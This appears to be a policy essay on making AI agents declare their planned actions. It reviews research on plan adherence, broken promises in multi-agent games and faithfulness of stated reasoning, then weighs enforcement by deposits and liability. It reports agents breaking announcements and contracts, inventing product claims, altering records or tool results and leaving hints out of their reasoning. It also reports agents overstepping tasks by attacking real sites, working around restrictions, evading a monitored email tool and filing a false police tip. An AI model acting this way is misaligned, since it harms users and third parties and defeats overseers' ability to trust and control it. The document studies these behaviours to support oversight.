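In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models write plans and then carry them out. The plan was part of the text an agent read before acting, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A run counted as following the plan if the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, even if it did other things in between.

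| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulation (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Agents were much less likely to follow longer plans. On the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable. If each step had an 85 percent chance of going as declared, agents would follow a five-step plan 44 percent of the time and a seven-step plan 32 percent. The actual decline was steeper, perhaps because tasks that need long plans are also harder. Requiring agents to declare everything they will do in a session would therefore produce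 many breaches, most of them probably innocent.

It would also produce many disputes over whether an agent had followed its plan. Two people judged this for 100 of the household runs, and their agreement scored 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and an agent's principal could often find a reasonable person to dispute that a breach had occurred.

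Raters agree much more easily when the plan uses a short list of standard phases. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which they gave coding agents a plan. The usual plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Two of the researchers and an automatic checker sorted 320 actions into these phases, with an agreement score of 0.99. Sorting an action into one of four phases is easier than deciding whether an agent has completed a step it described in its own words, so declarations with a fixed vocabulary would also be easier to check. However, a declaration such as "fix the bug" tells a reader very little about what the agent will change.

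Operators can also use software to enforce the plan. Oota and colleagues tested harnesses that gave the agent its declared steps in order, so it couldn't skip ahead. DeepSeek's success rate on household tasks rose from 48 percent to 84 percent when the harness divided the plan into subtasks and assigned each one in turn. On bug fixing, it rose from 36 percent to 44 percent. Even so, agents finished only about four-fifths of the steps in these household plans before they ran out of permitted actions.

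### Mistakes, changes of plan and lies

Suppose a coding agent declares that it will edit the billing file and then run the tests. It opens the file, finds that the bug is somewhere else, and edits a different file. A conformance check would record a breach. It would record the same breach if the agent had forgotten its plan, or had always meant to edit the second file and named the billing file to avoid questions.

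Agents seem to depart from their plans partly because they forget them. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agent every five steps, it departed from the plan less often and fixed more bugs. A reminder would do little for an agent that had a good reason to depart. But some departures looked like adaptation, such as those of GPT-5 mini, which usually skipped reproducing the bug and seemed to adjust its approach to the difficulty of the problem.

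Whether an agent should be free to revise its plan depends on the task. In Oota and colleagues' household tasks, all three models succeeded more often when they could revise the plan after each step than when they had to follow the original. On bug fixing, two of the three did better with the fixed plan. Liu and colleagues found that a poor plan was worse than no plan at all, so a rule that held agents strictly to bad plans would do damage. One compromise would be to let an agent change course if it first amends its declaration and states what it has learned. A reader could then check the agent's reason, for example that the bug was in a different file.

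Reviewers may not be good at spotting a bad plan in advance. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of the household plans, and the ratings barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (0.18 at most). A human expert might do better, but a plan's apparent quality is weak evidence that it will work.

Agents also promise to do things they have no means of doing. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about such promises. For example, a customer service agent might say it will check an order again tomorrow when nothing in its software will start it then. The agent may not mean to mislead, but the customer still waits for a check that won't happen. Software could catch many of these promises by comparing them with the agent's list of tools.

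Agents also sometimes lie. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes case studies in which an agent altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate particular dangers, so they don't indicate how common such behaviour is. To measure lying, researchers need evidence of what an agent intended when it made its declaration. One way to get it is to have the agent write a private plan before declaring its actions.

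### Promises between agents

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents in six games. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In each round, they wrote private plans, announced their intended actions to the group, read one another's announcements and then acted. There was no penalty for acting differently from what they had announced.

In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 of enjoyment, while an expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gains $3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gains $2. But a diner who orders the expensive dish while the other four order the cheap one gains $6.80 and leaves the others with $1.80. Each diner therefore wants the others to order cheaply and has a reason to promise to do the same.

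Agents in all-GPT-5.2 groups broke 96.7 percent of their announcements in this game. They nearly always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, GPT-5.2 broke only 15.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 percent in the effort game to 61.9 percent in a game where someone had to volunteer to make a sacrifice for the whole group. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. A principal who tested an agent in one kind of situation would learn little about its honesty in another.

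The break rate can also be a misleading measure of harm. Llama broke 98.4 percent of its announcements in the diners' game, slightly more than GPT-5.2, but it did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Its agents ended up with an average of $2.99 each, almost the best the group could do.

In the games where agents broke the most announcements, they had privately planned more than 90 percent of the breaks before hearing from the other agents. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its breaks, so it seems mostly to have changed its plan after reading the other announcements. The instructions may have encouraged lying, because the researchers told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked them separately what they would do and what they would say.

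An earlier experiment in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned announcements to nine models in one-round versions of the same games. The models departed from them in 56.6 percent of scenarios, but this is weaker evidence about honesty because they hadn't chosen the promises they broke. They took 72.9 percent of the opportunities to gain by departing from an announcement without harming the group, but 38.4 percent of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense.

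Agents that believe announcements can earn much less than agents that don't. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), one Llama agent played a dining game with four Claude agents and earned an average of 2 cents a round, while they earned $2.62 each. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. The paper also found that some agents kept trying to cooperate with partners that repeatedly promised cooperation and then defected, while others stopped. Requiring agents to exchange declarations could therefore hurt the principals of the more trusting ones.

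Non-binding messages can still increase cooperation. Lorè and colleagues ran ten-round games with four small models and found that messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents chose the mutually beneficial action by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma, where theory predicts that talk should have little effect. The experiment didn't measure whether agents did what they said they would do.

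### Repetition, contracts and reputation

Some agents became more truthful as the diners' game went on. When all five agents were Claude, all of them broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6 percent did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 percent. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them falsely announced the cheap dish in the first round, but by the fourth they were all truthfully announcing the expensive one. They still earned $2 each, so their declarations had become accurate but the agents were no more cooperative. Accurate declarations would be enough for a grid operator or another drone that only has to predict what the agents will do. Groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2 agents, however, were still breaking at least 90 percent of their announcements in the tenth round.

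*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. It tested six models in four games and scored the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7 |
| Changing partners, with records of their past behaviour | 23 to 32 |
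| Repeated games with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that acts for any agent that delegates to it | 70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on each agent's actions | 80 |

In theory, all four arrangements can support full cooperation, so the differences in results reflect how these models used them. Reputation was the weakest. Agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. The experiment measured cooperation rather than promise-keeping, but it suggests that publishing a record of each agent's broken declarations may achieve less than attaching a payment to each broken declaration.

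The contracts in that experiment moved money automatically, but agents often broke contracts they had to carry out themselves. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, gave three recent models 180 ready-made catering contracts and paired each model with a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, broke the contract in 90 percent of games, usually by withholding the final payment after receiving all the food. Gemini 3.6 Flash, playing the supplier, broke it in 16 percent of games. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the breaches, so difficulty wasn't the main cause.

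The breach rate depended heavily on the agents' instructions. The agents had originally been told only to maximise their own gain. When the researchers told them not to be the first to break the contract, or described incentives such as future business with the same partner, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. The agents also earned less, which gives a principal a reason to leave such instructions out. A deposit would be harder for a principal to avoid. If the customer had to put its final payment in escrow at the start, it couldn't withhold the money after the last delivery.

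An agent may also need help to respond to a penalty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote product listings for a simulated marketplace. When they faced competition, they invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, even though they had been told to be honest. The researchers then made complaints lower a seller's rating, which reduced its sales. The models made far fewer false claims when the software also prompted them after each drop in their rating to consider what might have caused it. Just stating the rating rule in the instructions didn't lead them to correct themselves in the same way. The false claims were about products, not future actions, but a fine for a false declaration would probably face the same problem, because the agent would have to learn of the fine and connect it to what it declared.

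An agent can also break a promise because it believes the wrong person. In the simulated workplace chats in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models and models that reason before answering dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they could. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised no longer wanted them to. Suppose an agent has promised the finance team that it will hold a payment until Friday. If a salesperson says there is no need to wait, the agent should still ask finance. Agents in the study did better when they had a rule about who could release a promise and a record of whether that person had done so.

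### Is the stated reason the real one?

Sato's draft would have agents record their reasons as well as their actions, but those reasons are useful only if they influenced what the agent did. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

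*Lie to Me* (2026) ran such a test on 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 7,161 of them (69.7 percent). The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend partly on the scoring method. A language model judged whether the hint was acknowledged, and a second method changed one model's rate from 81.0 to 71.9 percent and another's from 84.9 to 94.7 percent.

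Suppose a refund agent writes in its log, "Two identical charges within one minute, so the refund rule applies." The agent may instead have approved the refund because the customer's message included an instruction to do so. A signed log proves that the agent wrote this reason, but not that it would have refused the refund if there had been only one charge. If agents left out improper influences as often as these models left out hints, an auditor who read the logs of 1,000 improperly influenced refunds would find no mention of the influence in about 300.

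The auditor could learn more by rerunning the agent with one fact changed, as investigators could with a trading model suspected of spoofing. If the agent no longer issues the refund when the customer's sentence is removed, the sentence affected the decision, regardless of what is in the log.

Written reasoning seems more informative when the agent uses it to decide what to do. In Shi and colleagues' repeated games, each agent saw its private plan again just before acting. In the games where lying was most common, those plans revealed most of the lies in advance. In the one-round games, each model gave its action together with a brief explanation. Shi and colleagues used another model to score 20,428 explanations that accompanied broken announcements. Most showed little or no awareness that the agent was breaking its word, so a supervisor who searched them for signs of deception would have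 missed most of the broken announcements.

The private plans were also informative because the agents had been told that nobody else would see them. Under Sato's scheme, an agent's stated reason can affect whether it gets permission, so working notes that the agent doesn't write for a reviewer may be better evidence. Those notes would become less reliable if operators started rewarding or punishing agents for what they wrote there.

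### When agents went beyond their tasks

Some agents have caused trouble on real systems while doing roughly what they said they were doing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, four of Anthropic's models reached the open internet during security tests. Claude's test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

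Anthropic says that the models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. A declaration such as "attack the practice website" would have been sincere, and the attack would have matched it. A supervisor who also believed that the test was a simulation would have approved the declaration. Declaring the website's address could have helped if software had checked it against a list of the test machines. But a firewall could have blocked the connection without a declaration.

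A declaration might have been more useful if the agent had doubts. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. A supervisor who read that acknowledgement before the attack would have had good reason to stop it, but a scheme that checks only the name of the action would not have required anyone to read it.

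In October 2026 Anthropic reported other incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on live websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. A declaration could catch this kind of action, because almost any reviewer would find "Submit a form to a police website" strange. Software could also hold every submission to an outside website until a person approved it. Even a notice that needed no approval might have shortened the two months it took to detect and report the tip.

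In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests, and The Wall Street Journal attributed the decision partly to the model's deception and its difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Requiring agents to declare their actions would help more with overstepping than with deception. An agent that openly oversteps its task would declare the extra action, and the harness could refuse it, but a deceptive agent could declare something harmless and then do something else.

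An operator can also look for overstepping without relying on the agent's account. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares an agent's behaviour with a profile of its job, extracted from the employer's policies and the agent's configuration. On more than 10,000 test runs, the detector gave a run that had gone wrong a higher risk score than one that hadn't about 95 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when it had no information about the agent's job. It examined runs after they had finished, so it might have found the police tip within minutes, but only after Claude had sent it.

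## How could a duty to declare be enforced?

Enforcing a duty to declare takes several steps, and a principal that wants to mislead needs only one of them to fail. Suppose a manufacturer's agent buys parts on an online marketplace. On Monday it declares that it will buy 1,000 pressure sensors from a certain supplier at $50 each on Thursday, between 10 and 11 o'clock. The supplier sets the sensors aside and turns other buyers away, but on Thursday the agent buys only 700.

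### Catching an agent that files nothing

Because every order passes through the marketplace, it can easily catch an agent that files no declaration. If it accepts only orders with a declaration number, undeclared orders fail without anyone having to look for them. Stock exchanges and payment networks have the same control. Control over airspace is weaker, since radar can reveal an undeclared aircraft but can't keep it on the ground.

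An agent may find a way round the chokepoint. For example, the manufacturer's agent could email the supplier and pay by bank transfer. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. They describe an agent that avoids the email tool its operator monitors by writing its own code to send email. A check by the bank that holds the money is harder to avoid.

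Websites have less control than banks, at least in the United States. In August 2026, an appeals court lifted an order Amazon had won that stopped an AI tool made by Perplexity from buying things on Amazon for its users. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the tool had broken hacking laws by accessing its servers (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The ruling concerned hacking laws, so a website might still be able to require declarations in its terms of use. But an agent that shops through its user's account can look much like the user, and a duty that applied only to agents would give it a reason to pass as human. The marketplace could avoid this by requiring a declaration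 for every large order, whether a person or an agent places it.

The marketplace also needs to know who is liable if the declaration is false. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this "thin" identification, meaning that each action is tied to a human principal, and compares it to the checks banks must make on their customers.

### Making a declaration specific enough to breach

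If the agent had declared only that it would "buy sensors this week", buying 700 would not have been a breach, because the declaration gave no quantity. The supplier needs the quantity, the price and the time, preferably in separate fields that software can compare with the order.

Exact comparisons also cause fewer false alarms. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) divides lightweight checks on an agent's proposed action into exact checks, which never reject a valid action, and comparisons with an imperfect reference, which cause all the false alarms. Comparing 700 with 1,000 is exact, but deciding whether a purchase counts as "routine restocking" takes judgement. However, the paper assumes that the agent is faulty, not malicious. A malicious agent could state the quantity accurately and omit any details that would expose it.

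Enforcement depends on the form of the record as well as the form of the declaration. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, tested a system in which a company promises that its agent will not break certain rules, and software compares the promises with the agent's recorded actions. The software caught at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the 709 test runs that contained any. Many of the missed violations depended on facts that appeared only in conversation, such as whether a customer had agreed to a change. When the researchers had the agents' software record such facts in fixed fields, the detection rate rose to 79.8 percent overall, and from 18 to 60 percent on customer service tasks.

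Some tools are too general for this approach. An agent could declare "data analysis" and then run a program that also searches the network for passwords. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, points out that no analysis can predict what every possible program will do. It therefore proposes making high-risk agents use a restricted programming language that can express only the kinds of action they have declared.

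### Changing the plan

Suppose that on Wednesday a customer cancels an order with the manufacturer, which now needs only 700 sensors. If the marketplace banned changes to declarations, the agent would have to buy 300 sensors the manufacturer didn't need. If it allowed changes freely, the agent could amend its declaration to 700 at 9:59 on Thursday and pass the conformance check, even though the supplier had been turning away other buyers since Monday.

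The marketplace should therefore compare the purchase with the version of the declaration the supplier relied on, not the latest one. It could let the agent amend freely until noon on Tuesday, have the supplier set the sensors aside only then, and charge for later changes. It should also keep every version, because an agent that often amends its plans just before acting may be using its declarations to reserve stock for free.

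An agent may also fail to notice that its plan is out of date. In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes linking each planned action to the evidence for it. If the evidence changes, the agent may not take the action until it has reconsidered it. Any action outside the agent's mandate goes to a named person. Under this design, which Haryanto has not yet tested, the cancelled order would have suspended the purchase of 1,000 sensors. That would have protected the manufacturer from buying too many, but the supplier would still have had 300 left over.

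### Refusing the action or penalising it later

The marketplace could refuse any order that doesn't match its declaration. In this case that would make things worse, because the supplier would sell no sensors instead of 700. Refusal can block undeclared actions, but it can't make an agent carry out the action it declared. Refusal would be much more useful if the agent tried to order 50,000 sensors or send the payment to an unknown account.

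A system that refuses actions can also block legitimate ones. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test of its security system for agents on 50 ordinary actions, such as writing files and sending email. The system blocked none of them on its default setting and 18 on its strictest. A classifier trained to recognise malicious text caused 14 of the 18 errors by misclassifying ordinary actions as attacks.

The job profiles described in section 10 can also help screen requests before an agent acts. Copty and colleagues used a detector to classify requests as legitimate, out-of-scope, abusive or malicious. The detector's score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 45 to 79 percent when it was given a profile instead of the raw policies and settings. A system that refused every request this detector considered improper would still make many mistakes.

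Automatic checks cause little delay. In Hua and colleagues' system, recording and signing each action took less than 80 milliseconds, and storing the evidence for a session cost less than a cent. The delay is much longer when a person has to decide. For example, if nobody looks at the sensor order until noon, the agent will have missed the hour it declared.

Penalising mismatches later doesn't delay or block legitimate actions, but by then the harm has happened, and some of it goes undetected. Even with the better records, Hua and colleagues' system missed about one in five runs that contained a violation and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of those that contained none. It also relies on a user to notice and report the violation.

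The choice between refusing a mismatched order and penalizing it later depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action. Suppose one mismatched order in 50 would cause $20,000 of harm, and the other 49 are legitimate orders that cost $300 each to refuse. Refusing a mismatched order then prevents $400 of harm on average and costs $294, so it is just worthwhile. If the marketplace can recover nine-tenths of the loss afterwards, refusal prevents only $40 of harm on average, and a later penalty makes more sense.

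### A thousand cases a day

Even a very accurate check produces a lot of work. Suppose the marketplace handles one million actions a day, and the check wrongly reports a mismatch in 0.1 percent of them. Its staff would then have 1,000 false cases a day to review. At ten minutes each, these would take 167 hours, the full working day of 21 people. If the check also finds 50 real breaches that day, reviewers will see 20 false cases for every real one. That makes the hurried, unthinking approval mentioned in section 1 even more likely.

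The staff could review every case above a certain value and charge a small automatic fee for the rest. With a fee of $20, an honest agent would pay an average of two cents per action because of the check's mistakes. This would be better than reviewing a random tenth of the cases. Under random review, each breach the check found would have a one in ten chance of reaching a reviewer, so by the deterrence condition in section 3, the penalty would have to exceed ten times the gain.

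Another way to reduce the load is to let the agent handle refusals itself. In *Sapien* (2026), software checks each action against a policy for the task and sends any refusal back to the agent, which can then correct itself without involving the user. This works well if the agent has made a mistake. A dishonest agent could use the refusals to learn what will pass, so the marketplace should call in a person after the third or fourth refusal.

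### Telling a lie from a change of circumstances

If a reviewer asks why an agent bought only 700 sensors, the agent may answer that a customer cancelled. The reviewer can check this by asking to see the cancellation. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a test of software that automates such checks. Of 2,500 harmful requests, 175 broke none of the fixed rules, but the reasons given for them contradicted independent measurements. One request was for an emergency shutdown because of high temperatures, when sensors showed that temperatures were normal. The software rejected all 175, but a careful liar would choose a reason that no measurement could contradict, such as "our forecast changed".

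One departure therefore shows very little, but a pattern can show more. Suppose the agent has departed from its declared quantity 100 times, and in 65 of those cases it declared more than it bought. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, the expected number of overstatements is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 65 is three standard deviations above the expected number. An honest agent would overstate 65 or more times in about one of every 570 sets of 100 departures.

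That is strong evidence against an agent the marketplace already suspected, but weaker if it tests everyone. Of 10,000 honest agents, about 18 would reach 65 by chance. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **Honest errors fall equally on both sides.** They may not. If the supplier often runs short, an honest agent will often buy less than it declared and rarely more. An agent that pays more for one kind of error than the other also has reason to lean one way, like the wind farm in section 3.
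- **The departures are independent.** If they came in groups of ten, each with a single cause such as a cancelled contract, there would be only ten separate events, and 65 would be less than one standard deviation from chance.
- **The agent doesn't adjust its behaviour to the test.** It could order 1,001 sensors after declaring 1,000 and repeat this trick 30 times. It would then have 65 overstatements in 130 departures, exactly half.

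A better test would take account of size and profit. If the agent mostly drops purchases after the price has fallen elsewhere, it is probably using its declarations as free options. This doesn't prove that anyone lied, because the agent may have meant to buy when it filed. A bad forecasting model could also cause 65 overstatements. The marketplace could first tell the manufacturer about the pattern and penalise it only if the pattern continued, since the manufacturer could no longer claim not to know. Or it could limit the average error, as Britain's grid operator does, without trying to establish intent. For serious cases, investigators could rerun the agent with one fact changed, as they could with a trading model suspected of spoofing.

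An agent can defeat all these tests by repeatedly taking a new identity. If it does so after every 20 departures, 13 of them will typically be overstatements, and an honest agent would have at least that many about 13 percent of the time. Arbel and colleagues note that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so the marketplace should count departures by principal, not by agent. The principal could still set up a new company, but that takes time and money, and requiring a larger deposit from newcomers would make doing so less attractive.

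### Collecting the penalty

The company accused of a breach often holds the records that would prove it. Hua and colleagues make it costly to withhold them. The company that provides the agent pays a deposit into a smart contract before anyone uses the agent. After each action, the recording software sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far. A user who believes the agent has broken a promise files a claim and pays a bond, which goes to the company if the claim fails. The company then has three days to give an independent verifier the full record. If it doesn't, or if the record doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins.

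The record has to be made where the agent cannot alter it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in 2026. It found that the agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. Hua and colleagues' own design prevents an agent from changing the record unnoticed, but it relies on the company having installed the recording software honestly. A company that planned to deceive its users could tamper with the software before it recorded anything.

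*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties each action to the exact version of the rules that allowed it. An auditor could then repeat the decision months later, even if the company had since changed its rules.

### Sizing a deposit

A deposit avoids the problem of a principal that can't or won't pay. Suppose that by Thursday another supplier is selling the same sensors for $44. The agent would save $6,000 by abandoning its plan and buying all 1,000 from that supplier, so the deposit has to be larger than that. If the price rarely moves by more than 20 percent in three days, a deposit of $10 a sensor would nearly always be enough. Setting the deposit per sensor also keeps the penalty in proportion, since the manufacturer would lose $3,000 rather than all $10,000 if the agent bought 700 sensors as declared.

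At an interest rate of 8 percent a year, locking up $10,000 for three days to back one declaration costs about $7. A company that always had 500 such declarations open would have $5 million locked up, which would cost it $400,000 a year. A large manufacturer could afford this more easily than a small one with the same number of orders.

It also matters who receives the money. If it goes to the supplier, the supplier could gain by making the purchase fail, for example by not answering the agent until after 11 o'clock. If it goes to the marketplace, the supplier gets no compensation for the buyers it turned away.

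The deposit also has to cover all the copies of an agent. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, a company deposits 1 ether and promises 0.1 ether for each violation, which covers ten claims. But copies of an agent share the same faults, so a thousand users could have a claim on the same day, and most would have to wait until the company added more money. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also make its own agent break a promise, claim the payouts itself and empty the deposit before real users could file. This would ruin the company's reputation, so the company could probably do it only once under the same name.

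Electricity planning in Ohio shows how much a financial commitment can change what companies declare. In 2025, AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had requests from 50 prospective data center customers for a total of 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand. New rules then required large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the energy they predicted they would use (WYSU, 2025), and to pay a non-refundable fee for a study of their project. By September 2025, companies had paid the fee for only 13 gigawatts (AEP, 2025). By February 2026, the total had fallen to 5.6 gigawatts (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?*).

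AEP says the rules filtered out speculative projects. According to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association replies that the utility's figures were inflated from the start. Both could be right, since requests that cost nothing are easy to inflate. But some companies with real plans may have gone to other states to avoid the cost, and we can't tell how many from the totals.

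The marketplace could also suspend an agent or its principal. Suspension needs no deposit or court case. It hurts most when the principal has nowhere else to trade, but it can then be too harsh for a minor breach. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent that overstated a few orders should perhaps lose the right to reserve stock but still be allowed to buy it.

### Who is liable for a false declaration

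Deposits cover only the losses somebody foresaw. To recover any others, the supplier would have to claim against the manufacturer or the company that developed the agent. Regulators and courts have not yet had to decide who is responsible for a false declaration of this kind, but they have started to decide this for other things agents do.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A breach of consumer law can cost a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites this case alongside one in California, where a court allowed a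 claim to proceed that Workday, which supplied AI screening software, had acted as an employer's agent. Suppliers of AI systems may therefore be liable too.

California law also prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. This could matter a great deal when agents hire other agents. Srinivasan (2026) points out that if three companies' systems interact, the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence, and that a company may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

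US federal policy is less settled. Senior officials in the Trump administration argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules for AI. However, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays when a rogue agent causes damage. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

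It makes sense to hold the principal liable first for false declarations, because it benefits from the purchase, it can change the agent's instructions, and the marketplace already knows who it is. If the fault lies in the model, the principal could try to recover its loss from the developer. The declarations would help to show that the model was at fault. If 200 unrelated buyers using the same model all overstate their orders, the model is probably the cause. But the principal may not recover much. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a manufacturer that paid $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000.

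The hardest case is an agent with no identifiable principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions an agent that keeps running after its owner has died, and one whose owner hides behind anonymous companies. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. Each of its official actions would need a digital certificate, and the company would lose money if it broke the law. An agent would have less reason to abandon its identity, because it would also lose the company's assets. The proposal relies on AI systems responding sensibly to the threat of losing money. The marketplace experiment in section 10 suggests they may not do so without prompting.

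Without such a company, a chokepoint could refuse to deal with an agent that has no principal and no deposit. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends holding an agent's creator or operator liable at first, then moving gradually to insurance and deposits.

### Whether a false declaration is worth having

One objection is that declarations add cost without making anyone safer. A dishonest agent will file a false declaration, and the marketplace could cap orders and block unknown accounts without knowing any agent's plans. At $30 an hour, reviewing the 1,000 false cases alone would cost $5,000 a day.

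The usual reply is that even a false declaration creates evidence. If the agent declares every month that it will buy 1,000 sensors but buys only 700, the manufacturer can't later claim that it always planned to buy 700. Buying 700 sensors is legal, and a log of the purchases would show nothing wrong. The supplier can complain only because the agent said it would buy 1,000.

The reply is much weaker when the action is harmful in itself. If an agent deletes a customer database, the log records the deletion, and a declaration of "routine maintenance" shows only that the agent or its principal may also have lied. That could help to prove intent, but a rule that blocked the deletion would have been far more useful. Even for the sensors, the declaration is useful evidence only if it gave a number, someone other than the manufacturer kept a copy, and the manufacturer is still trading under the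 same name when the supplier complains.
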